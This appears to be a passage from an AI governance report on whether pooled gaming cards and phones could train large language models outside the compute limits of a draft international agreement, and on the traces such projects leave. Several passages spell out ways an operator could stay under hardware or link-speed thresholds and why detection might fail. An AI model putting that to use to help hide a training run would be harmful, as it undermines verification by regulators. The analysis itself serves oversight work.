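Gaming cards face few of these problems. They have fans, draw power from the wall and run the same Nvidia software as AI chips. In 16-bit training on a single card, Schultheis and Alistarh reached 59 to 81 per cent of peak speed on the RTX 4090 and 78 to 85 per cent on the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti. *CART* (2026) reported about 50 per cent on an RTX 3090, and *Asuka-FM* (2026), which trained an image generator, reported about the same on an RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 was twice as fast as the A40, an older data-centre card.

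These shares of peak speed are higher than those of many AI chips, partly because the cards' peaks are lower. Nvidia halves the cards' speed in ordinary 16-bit training, which gives the memory more time to supply data. An RTX 5090 needs 117 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak, less than half as many as an H100.

In the most relevant experiment, Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s at first and 96 later. Each card averaged 238 trillion FLOP/s in the group of 24 and 192 trillion in the group of 96. The first figure is above the card's 16-bit peak of 210 trillion because the cards did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit form, which is twice as fast. Allowing for that, they ran at about 73 and 59 per cent of peak.

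The whole run took less than 18 days and used about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. The 96 cards also exceeded the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but the 24 cards amounted to only about 5. At the speed Luo and colleagues measured, 24 cards would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 20 days while staying under the hardware limit.

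*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by Erich Grunewald for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It expected the gap to widen because data-centre chips were improving faster and manufacturers had reasons to keep the two markets apart. Gaming cards also had practical drawbacks, including Nvidia's driver software, the cards' shape and licence terms that forbid their use in data centres. Grunewald judged that a substantial engineering effort could overcome these. The study drew on a literature review, interviews with experts on distributed computing and a simulation of how many cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035.

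The judgement about engineering has held up well, at least for small models. Luo and colleagues modified Nvidia's driver to speed up communication between cards. They put the cost of an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour, compared with $4.00 to rent an H200, an AI chip with the H100's peak speed and more memory. The gaming card offered 2.7 times more peak speed per dollar than the H200, slightly below the three to six times that IAPS had estimated.

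The gap in speed is harder to assess. An H100 has six times the 16-bit peak of the RTX 4090, the best gaming card when the study appeared. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems, 12 times the peak of the RTX 5090. By that measure the gap doubled in one generation, much faster than the study projected. The gap can be far smaller in practice. The B300s in the *Beam Model Technical Report* ran at 21 per cent of peak and each delivered about 470 trillion FLOP/s, only 2 to 2.5 times as much as Luo and colleagues' cards. Those cards had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic and a small model, so the gap in training large models is probably between that figure and 12 times.

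### What sets AI chips apart physically

Much of the difference in arithmetic speed between gaming cards and AI chips comes from a business decision. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same generation of technology as the RTX 5090 gaming card and has the same memory bandwidth, but it has three times the memory and reaches 504 trillion FLOP/s instead of 210.

Memory is a more fundamental difference. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor in the same package. The short distance leaves room for far more connections. An H100 has 5,120 data connections to its memory, an RTX 5090 has 512 and an iPhone 17 Pro has 64. Gaming cards partly make up for this by running each connection faster, but the H100 still has almost twice the bandwidth of the RTX 5090.

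Nobody can add high-bandwidth memory to a finished card. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards with upgraded memory chips and a shape better suited to data centres, but the added memory is of the same slower kind. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory are visible on a bare chip, so an inspector who doubts a label could look for them. A rule that defined AI chips by this memory would be easy to apply and would exclude every consumer device discussed here, including the RTX 5090s that Luo and colleagues used to train their model.

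AI chips also have much faster links to one another than consumer GPUs do. An H100 can exchange 900 GB/s with neighbouring chips, compared with at most 128 GB/s for an RTX 5090. This difference matters a great deal when devices are pooled, though little when one is used alone.

### How much of the peak is usable

The estimates below are for a single device continuously training a model it can handle. The last column compares them with an H100 running at 500 trillion FLOP/s, about half its peak.

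| Device | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Usable share, low | Usable share, high | Usable speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Number to match a working H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 10 | 2% | 20% | 0.2–2 | 250–2,500 |
| Laptop with built-in graphics | 15 | 10% | 50% | 1.5–7.5 | 70–330 |
| Console | 21 | 0% | 30% | 0–6 | 80 or more |
| Top gaming card | 210 | 50% | 80% | 105–170 | 3–5 |

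The range for gaming cards is the most reliable because several groups have measured it. The low figure for phones is close to the OnePlus result without a cooler, and the high figure is what the iPhone achieved before it heated up. The laptop figures are guesses based on the iPhone, whose graphics processor is closely related to the M5's, and on the DGX Spark. There are no comparable measurements for consoles. Their low figure assumes that the manufacturer's locks hold, and their high figure assumes that someone gets past the locks and writes the necessary software.

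Comparing peak speeds suggests that nearly five gaming cards match one H100, which is roughly right. It also suggests that about 100 flagship phones match one, but the real number is 2.5 to 25 times higher.

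## Whether many devices can work as one

Devices in a pool must keep exchanging numbers to train a single model, because each device processes only part of the training data or holds only part of the model. The share of their combined speed that the pool achieves depends on the links between the devices and on how the operator divides the work.

### Two ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every worker (one device, or a few acting as a unit) holds the whole model and trains on its own share of the data. At each step, the workers average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so their models stay identical.

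In model parallelism, the workers hold different parts of one model. A language model is a stack of similar layers, called blocks. The usual method for slow links, pipeline parallelism, gives each worker a few consecutive blocks. A worker takes the previous worker's output, runs it through its own blocks and passes the result on. After the last worker measures the model's error, gradients travel back along the chain. Tensor parallelism splits each block among several workers, but they then have to combine partial results several times per block.

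Phones are badly suited to both data parallelism and model parallelism. In data parallelism they run out of memory, since a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 GB and an iPhone 17 Pro allows an app about 6 GB. In model parallelism each phone needs less memory but has to send data at every step. In *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training*, Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) calculated that a 7-billion-parameter model would need 65 GB per device with data parallelism on 128 devices, 25 GB with a pipeline of 32 devices, and 1 GB with the two combined on about 4,000 devices. Only tensor parallelism brought the requirement below 512 MB, which they take to be the most a phone app can use.

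That limit is too strict for recent flagship phones. A phone like the one Geyko and colleagues tested could take part in a combined scheme for models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, but not 70 billion, for which Xue and colleagues put the requirement at 14 GB. For flagship phones, the links are therefore a bigger obstacle than memory, at least for models of moderate size.

### The traffic and the links

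One full update of a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form is 14 GB, or 112 gigabits. The time to send it once depends on the link:

| Link | Speed | Time to send 14 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Slow home upload | 20 Mbit/s | 93 minutes |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 31 minutes |
| Recent iPhone's USB cable, at best | 10 Gbit/s | 11 seconds |
| Draft agreement's bandwidth threshold | 25 Gbit/s | 4.5 seconds |
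| Link between H100s | 900 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |

Training a model can take 100,000 steps or more. With an exchange after every step, the slow home connection would need almost 18 years for the uploads alone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the source of the 60 Mbit/s figure, uses the same calculation to get 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

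Pipelines send less data at a time, but they send it constantly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a model in which 5,120 numbers represent each token as it passes from block to block. For a text of 4,096 tokens, 671 megabits cross every boundary between workers. One block of this model has about 310 million parameters, so at 16 bytes per parameter it takes up 5 GB and barely fits on an iPhone 17 Pro.

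A phone in the middle of the chain has to upload its results to the next phone and its gradients to the previous one, which takes 67 seconds per text at 20 Mbit/s. The calculation takes less than 8 seconds at the 1 trillion FLOP/s that Geyko and colleagues' iPhone sustained, so the phone would be calculating for only about a tenth of the time. Over a 10 Gbit/s cable, the same upload takes 0.13 seconds and hardly slows the phone down. Phones gathered in one place would therefore have a large advantage, provided that the operator can wire them together.

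Larger models make pipelines more efficient. Doubling the width of a model doubles the traffic at each boundary but quadruples the calculation in each block, so devices spend a larger share of their time calculating. Phones can hardly benefit from this, because a wider block would no longer fit in their memory. The operator would have to split it among several phones, which would reintroduce the heavy traffic of tensor parallelism.

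### Sending less, and less often

Developers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is a form of data parallelism in which each worker trains alone for many steps before the workers average their changes. In tests, workers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the traffic 500-fold.

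Workers can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), workers divide each update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each chunk. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, so a chunk shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. Workers keep what they did not send and add it to their next update, so most of the information arrives eventually. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduces the update to about 190 MB. The slow home connection could upload that in 77 seconds and would have to do so only once every 30 steps.

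However, each worker in this scheme downloads the updates of all the others. That is manageable with 20 workers, but with 10,000, each would have to download almost 2 terabytes per exchange unless intermediate servers added up the updates first.

Infrequent exchange also increases the amount of computing needed. Workers that train separately produce different models, and averaging these gives a slightly worse model than ordinary training would. Epoch AI cites experiments in which eight workers needed 1.5 times as much computing as one worker to get the same result. Extending that trend, it estimates that 10,000 workers would need six times as much. The same trend gives about 15 times as much for a million workers, though nobody has tested anything close to either number of workers.

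DiLoCo is also of little use for training a large model from scratch on phones, because each worker still has to hold the whole model. Phones would need compression that works in pipelines. Avraham and colleagues built their model so that workers can send about 51 numbers and reconstruct the full 5,120 from them without loss. This restricts the model, which has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape. With this 100-fold compression, the phone in the example above would upload for 0.7 seconds and calculate for 8. Compression would not shorten latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, so that problem would remain.

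### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The table covers community runs. The totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B are based on the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Total FLOP | Workers | Efficiency |
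|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s in all | Calculating 82% of the time |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants, almost certainly with data-centre chips | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI's Templar network) | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | Calculating 94.5% of the time |
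| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, many with gaming cards, and 44 of the company's own | 24% of peak speed |

Only Pluralis-8B relied on consumer devices to any extent. Covenant-72B used B200s, which are AI chips a generation newer than the H100. Consilience's workers exchanged updates to a complete model, which takes up 640 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, far more than a home computer's graphics cards hold.

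The percentages in the last column measure different things. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B report how much of the time the chips were calculating, however slowly. The amount of text each participant processed per round implies that Covenant-72B's chips averaged about 500 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a fifth of their peak. That is similar to what the B300s achieved in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so training over the internet seems to have slowed these chips only slightly.

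However, the participants' connections were probably faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 Mbit/s and an average of 70 seconds per exchange, but at that speed one update of a 72-billion-parameter model would take 143 seconds to upload, even after 146-fold compression. The result therefore shows that well-connected servers in different places can train a model together, but it is weak evidence that devices on home connections could do the same.

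The models have varied a good deal in quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored slightly lower, at 65.6 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and Consilience 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues attribute Covenant-72B's remaining differences from data-centre models to training data and methods rather than to the internet links.

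Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training runs over the internet were unlikely to catch up with those of the leading companies this decade. The largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models, but had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. Epoch AI thought finding enough computers was a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

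A training run could exceed a fixed compute limit while using far less compute than the leading companies' runs. All four runs exceeded 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft would forbid, so a run a little more than twice as large would exceed that limit.

### How much of Pluralis-8B ran on consumer hardware

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days in May and June 2026. They cut the model into seven stages and gave the five middle stages mostly to volunteers. Volunteers whose machines met the requirements could join without having their identity approved. The run processed 170,000 tokens per second. Its throughput per unit of peak speed was 63 per cent of that of H100s training a similar model in one data centre. The model's error was slightly higher than in a comparison run on a dedicated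 cluster.

The requirements excluded most homes. Each machine needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a 200 Mbit/s download speed and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The median participant had 504 GB of main memory. Few home computers have that much, so presumably many volunteers were using servers they owned or rented.

Gaming cards also supplied a smaller share of the computing than of the machines. Of the volunteers' machines, 55 per cent had a gaming card (an RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, on 24 machines rated at 504 trillion FLOP/s each. If its other 20 machines were equally fast, the company provided more than half of the pool's peak speed, and gaming cards provided only about an eighth.

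The middle stages show most clearly how much efficiency is lost when hardware is dispersed. Their cards reached 19 to 22 per cent of peak speed, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for Pluralis's own machines in the first and last stages. For a typical batch, they calculated for 276 milliseconds and waited for 139. Some of the idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare capacity in these stages in case volunteers left. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s minimum made no difference, and the main limits were delay and card speed.

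Gathering the cards in one place works better. Over the whole run, the pool averaged about 9,000 trillion FLOP/s, about as much as 18 H100s running at half their peak speed. Luo and colleagues' 96 RTX 5090s, which were in one place, delivered about twice that with half the pool's combined rated speed, though they trained a smaller model and used 8-bit arithmetic.

### Experiments with phones

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model on a pool of real phones. The closest experiment used a single phone. In *iOS as Acceleration*, Chen (2025) connected an iPhone 16 by cable to a desktop computer from 2013 and used both to train ResNet-34, a small image-recognition model. Adding the phone cut the time for twenty batches from 263 seconds to 146, a reduction of 44 per cent. With an older iPhone 11 Pro, the reduction was 22 per cent.

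Adding the iPhone 16 made training only 1.8 times as fast, even though the phone's rated speed is about 30 times that of the desktop's processor. Chen had to rebuild the model's layers by hand for the phone and found the approach impractical for language models.

Google trains much smaller models on far more phones. Its Gboard keyboard uses federated learning, in which phones train on their owners' typing and send back only changes to the model. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) puts the number of available phones at about 13 million in the United States and 8 million in India. The server picks a small share of them for each training round, and a phone takes part only while it is charging and on an unmetered connection.

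The keyboard models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. In *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), phones trained models of 9 and 11 million parameters from scratch in 3,000 rounds. An update to the larger model is 11 MB in the 8-bit format the phones used, and uploads in under five seconds at 20 Mbit/s. An 8-bit update to a 7-billion-parameter model would take 47 minutes. Google has therefore solved the problem of coordinating millions of phones, but only for models small enough to avoid memory and bandwidth limits.

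For larger models, the only evidence comes from simulations. Xue and colleagues propose a system called CLEAVE, in which a central server splits every matrix multiplication into small pieces, sends them to phones and laptops, and assembles the results. Each device needs only 267 MB of memory, and the traffic per device falls as more devices join. But the server needs a 200 Gbit/s connection, which only a data centre is likely to have.

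Their estimates of its speed conflict. In one, 512 devices process a batch for a 13-billion-parameter model in 16.6 seconds. In another, 1,024 devices take 1,037 seconds for a batch of the same size. The shorter time relies on an example in which each device multiplies 10 rows by 10 columns, calculating 100 entries of the result. To finish that multiplication, each of the 512 devices would have to calculate about 1.3 million entries. The longer time is therefore more credible. It implies that the devices reach about 0.16 per cent of their peak speed, compared with 20 per cent for the shorter time.

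*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that phones and similar devices could train large models. It puts the combined speed of five years' worth of smartphones at 9,278 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or more than 9 million H100-equivalents. But that figure adds up the phones' rated speeds, and at 0.16 per cent of those speeds it would fall to about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

There is even less evidence on phones gathered into a cluster. Google and the University of California, San Diego planned a cluster of 2,000 used phones for the autumn of 2026 to run software for university classes. New Atlas reports that it should provide about as much computing as 50 servers. According to the researchers, quoted by PhoneArena, a key challenge is finding jobs that fit into 8 to 12 GB of memory. They also do not know how often phones will fail under constant load, which anyone training a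 model on phones would also need to know.

Adapters, the small add-ons used in fine-tuning, are much easier to train on many phones. Each phone stores the original model in compressed form and exchanges only the adapter, which has less than 1 per cent as many parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter model that Geyko and colleagues used, the adapter is less than 60 MB and takes up to 24 seconds to send at 20 Mbit/s. A pool of phones could plausibly fine-tune an existing model of this size with ordinary data parallelism, but it could not train the model from scratch.

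### Slow and vanishing devices

In ordinary training, every worker waits for all the others at each step, so the slowest worker limits the speed of the whole run, and one worker dropping out can stop it. Interruptions are a problem even in data centres. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

That is about one interruption per 50,000 hours of work by a single chip. Xue and colleagues assume that a consumer device drops out once in 100 hours, so a pool of 1,024 would lose one about every six minutes. At that rate, a pool of 32,000 phones would lose one every 11 seconds. Phones that stay with their owners would drop out even more often. They are idle for about eight hours a day, so if each worked one session a night, the pool would lose an average of more than one phone per second during the night.

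The Pluralis-8B training run handled moderate turnover among its machines well. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and those remaining in each stage took on the work. When many volunteers left at once, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. In smaller tests, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines, and got worse only when fewer than about 85 per cent of them successfully averaged their parameters.

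Joining took much longer than leaving. A new machine had to follow the run for 400 steps while the others gradually corrected its out-of-date parameters, then do another 100 trial steps before its work counted. This took about seven hours at the run's normal pace, so a phone available for eight hours a night would spend nearly all of that time preparing to join. Pluralis's own machines could skip the wait because they fetched current parameters quickly from one another, and phones gathered in one place presumably could too.

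The number of machines that can work together is also limited. Pluralis admitted no more than about 60 volunteers at a time. It chose not to add machines to its slowest stage, because more copies of a stage would have drifted further apart and slowed learning. Each middle stage had about 16 copies. The same run would take about 9,000 phones, each running at 1 trillion FLOP/s, even if none ever waited. With one block per phone, every block would have nearly 300 copies. It is unknown whether so many copies can stay close enough together.

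### Inference and trial answers

Inference requires far less communication than training. A device that holds a whole model only has to receive a question and return an answer, both as text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB and uploads in a fraction of a second on a home connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference for verification, by limiting a group of chips to links that can carry text but are too slow for gradients.

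Phones can already run small models on their own, though heat slows them down. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro slowed from 40 to 24 tokens per second under sustained load, while a Samsung S24 Ultra slowed by only 15 per cent. Larger models need several devices. *Prima.cpp* (Li et al., 2026) spread a 70-billion-parameter model over four home devices and generated one token every 0.67 seconds. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 26 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

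Inference has also become a large part of training. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach existing models to reason. The model produces many trial answers to problems, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. Producing the answers usually takes more processor time than learning from them, and outside devices can do this work because the answers don't depend on one another.

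The devices need updated copies of the model, but in the asynchronous version of the method they may use a copy that is two to five steps old, so they can download the next one while they work. A 7-billion-parameter model stored in 4-bit form takes up 3.5 GB and downloads in under five minutes at 100 Mbit/s. Home connections usually download faster than they upload, which suits work with large downloads and small uploads.

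Prime Intellect tested this approach in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet at the time. More than 800 nodes helped further train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The trainer discarded groups of answers that had all scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from them. This shifted even more of the work to the outside machines, which used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model.

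At that ratio, an operator who kept the updates within the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could use another 64 on devices elsewhere to generate answers. The draft's clause on networked chips would presumably cover those devices, but a limit on link speeds would not stop them, because each would only be running a model and sending text.

In a later project, SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect split models among machines on the internet to generate training data, without updating the models on those machines. The company carried out INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning run, in one data centre. It evidently preferred to use chips in one place when suitable ones were available.

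Consumer devices have two advantages in this kind of work. Generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where phones lag AI chips least. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* found that much of a phone's neural processor sits idle while the phone writes a single answer, so it can also use that spare capacity to write several answers at once, as reinforcement learning requires.

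Generating many answers at once helps AI chips more than consumer devices, because AI chips can hold many more answers in memory. A phone is also limited to small models, and at 24 tokens per second it needs about seven minutes to generate an answer of 10,000 tokens. If the trainer updates the model every minute, that answer arrives too late to be useful. Gaming cards are better candidates, but QwQ-32B in 16-bit form takes up 64 GB, which is all the memory of two RTX 5090s.

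### Estimates of pooling efficiency

The estimates below are for training a language model with several billion parameters from scratch. Pooling efficiency is the share of a device's usable speed alone that it keeps when working in a pool. The last two columns combine this efficiency with the earlier estimates of usable speed for single devices. As before, a working H100 runs at 500 trillion FLOP/s.

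| Pool | Pooling efficiency, low | Pooling efficiency, high | Devices to match a working H100 | Devices for 10^24 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered gaming cards | 50% | 90% | 3–10 | 200–600 |
| Dispersed gaming cards | 5% | 40% | 7–95 | 500–6,000 |
| Gathered phones | 5% | 50% | 500–50,000 | 32,000–3.2 million |
| Dispersed phones | 0.5% | 20% | 1,250–500,000 | 80,000–32 million |

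The figures for gathered gaming cards are the most reliable. The cards that Luo and colleagues tested kept roughly 75 to 90 per cent of the efficiency that single cards reached in other experiments. The low figure allows for larger models, which the operator would have to split among cards. For dispersed cards, the high figure comes from the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, and the low figure allows for slower connections and many more participants.

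The phone estimates are much less certain. For gathered phones, the high figure depends on cables removing most of the delay and the operator keeping thousands of phones at a similar speed. The low figure applies if failures and uneven heating waste most of the time. For dispersed phones, the low figure comes from the slower of Xue and colleagues' simulations, in which devices working alone would have used about 30 per cent of their peak. The high figure depends on Pluralis's methods working about half as well on phones as on graphics cards.

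The table counts only the time when devices are available. If dispersed phones work for eight hours a day, the operator needs three times as many, or between 240,000 and 95 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. The upper number is about 8 per cent of the smartphones shipped each year. Any extra computing to make up for infrequent exchanges would increase these numbers further.

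## Signs left by devices gathered in one place

An operator who gathers phones in one place could leave traces at each stage, from buying them to throwing them away. A collection of 2.5 million phones, each rated at 4 trillion FLOP/s, would match the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 5 watts each, the phones would draw 12.5 MW. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, so 10,000 would draw a similar amount to the phones, about 13 MW.

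The phones would do far less computing with the same power. By the earlier estimates, 2.5 million phones would match between 50 and 5,000 working H100s. Those estimates are for flagship phones, so they probably overstate what these phones could do. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take them between five days and fifteen months. An operator who could wait a year would need between 32,000 and 3.2 million phones, so this example is near the upper end. With fewer phones, the signs in the table would shrink roughly in proportion.

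| Sign | Rough size | Who holds the data | What foreign services could see | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk orders | 500 tonnes of phones | Manufacturers, distributors | Sales by companies in their own country | Shop chains, mobile operators |
| Customs and resale records | 2.5 million items | Customs agencies, online marketplaces | Exporters' records, public listings | Refurbishing, re-export |
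| Payments | $1.25 billion | Banks | Payments through their own banks | Wholesale trade |
| Recruitment | 50 installers for a year, plus engineers | Employers, job sites | Public job adverts | Repair shops, app testing, phone farms |
| Construction | 5,000 m² of floor | Planning offices, builders | New buildings and substations | Warehouses |
| Electricity | 12.5 MW, day and night | Power company | Power lines, but not meter readings | Cryptocurrency mines, factories |
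| Heat | 12.5 MW | Anyone with a thermal camera nearby | Thermal satellite images | Cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| Network links | 2.5 million cables or radio links | Equipment sellers, internet provider | Very little | Device testing |
| Discarded parts | 25,000 phones a month | Recyclers | Very little | Refurbishing |

These sizes assume that a phone costs $500 and weighs 200 g, a worker installs 200 phones a day, a square metre of floor holds 500, and 1 per cent fail each month.

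### Orders, imports and payments

Sales records are among the best evidence about AI chips because so few companies make the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker's $120 million order that was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. Smugglers still get many chips past such checks. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter is detected, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

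Phones would be much harder to track, since manufacturers ship 2.5 million of them every 18 hours. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking customs data for a surge in AI hardware far beyond what a country's declared facilities need. Phones have no such baseline because nearly everyone buys them.

A surge in phone imports would be easier to spot in a small country than in a large one. The world buys about one new phone a year for every seven people. At that rate, another 2.5 million phones would raise a year's imports by about a third in a country of 50 million people, and customs officials would almost certainly notice. In a country of 1.4 billion, the increase would be about 1 per cent. A country that makes its own phones might have no imports to examine.

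Resale listings are also less informative for phones than for export-controlled AI chips, because advertising ten thousand used phones is ordinary business. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for AI chips under American export controls, each of which was itself evidence of smuggling. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

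Some of the trade in used phones is criminal, so an investigator who learned of a building full of phones would probably first suspect illegal refurbishing, theft or smuggling. LatestLY's *Illegal Mobile Manufacturing Racket Busted in Karol Bagh* describes a workshop in Delhi that bought old phones from scrap dealers and rebuilt them for sale. It ran for nearly two years before police raided it and seized more than 1,800 phones. The Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown* reports that officers in London have seized thousands of handsets in a campaign against thieves and international smugglers.

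The cost is a more revealing sign, since new phones for this collection would cost nearly four times as much as 10,000 H100s. Banks already report suspicious transactions to governments, and Wasil and colleagues cite an American case in which one report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But phone wholesalers routinely handle large sums, so a bank would be more likely to question a new company with no shops or customers.

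None of this helps much with gaming cards. The 200 to 600 cards that could complete the forbidden run in a year cost $400,000 to $1.2 million at list price and are a tiny share of a year's sales.

### Workers, landlords and neighbours

Human sources may matter more than records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. It also describes the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, which depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

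A collection of phones would need more workers than a data centre of the same useful capacity, because people would have to unpack, connect and replace millions of small devices. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect all of these workers if they reported violations. Its whistleblower clauses extend to contractors, suppliers and family members, and it would have governments offer asylum to those who report violations.

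They do not propose paying informants, which could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. Wasil and colleagues are more favourable to rewards. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to, and three people shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch.

Money and protection help only if the informant understands what is happening. Racks of phones are already well known from phone farms, which generate fake clicks, views and followers. GadgetMatch's *Hundreds of iPhones, thousands of SIM cards used in Thailand click farm* describes a raid on two rented houses that held 474 iPhones and 347,200 SIM cards. Fraud Blocker, which sells protection against fake clicks, visited farms in Hanoi in June 2026 and reported in *A Rare Look at the “Box Phone Farms”* (2026) that stacked boxes have replaced the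 familiar walls of glowing screens. A technician who installed similar boxes for a training project could easily mistake the project for a phone farm. The engineers who wrote the training software would know its real purpose, but there might be only a few dozen of them.

Neighbours and landlords may notice a site without knowing its purpose. In The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), police describe residents who complained of strange noises from buildings that turned out to contain mining machines. Bitcoin miners also moved into a half-empty Malaysian shopping mall in early 2022. Their machines were gone by early 2025, but only after a video of the operation went viral on TikTok. By May 2026 a deputy minister was urging homeowners to keep an eye on their tenants, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700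 Mln A Year* (2026).

### Electricity

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night than during the day, while a computing site uses about the same amount around the clock. A power company could see a constant load of 12.5 MW in its records but, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, it wouldn't know the cause. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and the estimate probably missed many others.

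Smaller sites are harder to identify because far more businesses resemble them. At 1 MW, the same pattern could come from a hotel, a cold store or a telephone exchange. At 100 kW, Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing to distinguish a computing site from millions of other American businesses.

Malaysia has nevertheless found thousands of sites of about that size. *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (The Block, 2025) reports that the national power company identified 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025 that had stolen electricity to mine cryptocurrency. The losses were 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or about 330,000 ringgit per site. At 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for 84 kW for a year, enough to run about 17,000 phones or nearly 150 RTX 5090s. The average site's actual power draw could easily be half or double that,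 because nobody has published how long the average site ran.

The company could find such small sites because the miners were stealing electricity. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* describes a pilot project that puts meters on local transformers. If more power leaves a transformer than the customers' meters record, someone is probably stealing the difference. Police then narrow the search with handheld power sensors and with drones that look for unexpected heat.

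A customer who pays the bill leaves no such gap, and the share of thieves who are detected is unknown. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told the German broadcaster DW that the loss figure covers only the premises inspectors found.

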